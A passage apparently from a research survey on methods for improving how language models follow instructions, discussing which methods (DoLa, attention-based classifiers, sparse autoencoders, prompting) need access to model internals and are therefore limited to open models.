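Although DoLa is a contrast method, it needs access to the model's internals because it reads intermediate layers. Zhou and colleagues' classifier also needs this access because it uses attention weights. In practice, this restricts outside users to open models. Da Silva and colleagues tested only open models for this reason, and Wu and colleagues chose Gemma partly because trained autoencoders already existed for it. Hagström and colleagues applied only prompting methods to the three models they reached through a commercial interface,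 which were GPT-4.1, its smaller version and Cohere's Command A.

The developers of closed models have full access to them and could apply any of these methods. Everyone else can use the methods mainly on small and medium-sized open models. These are also the models that most often ignore instructions, so the restriction is less of a problem.
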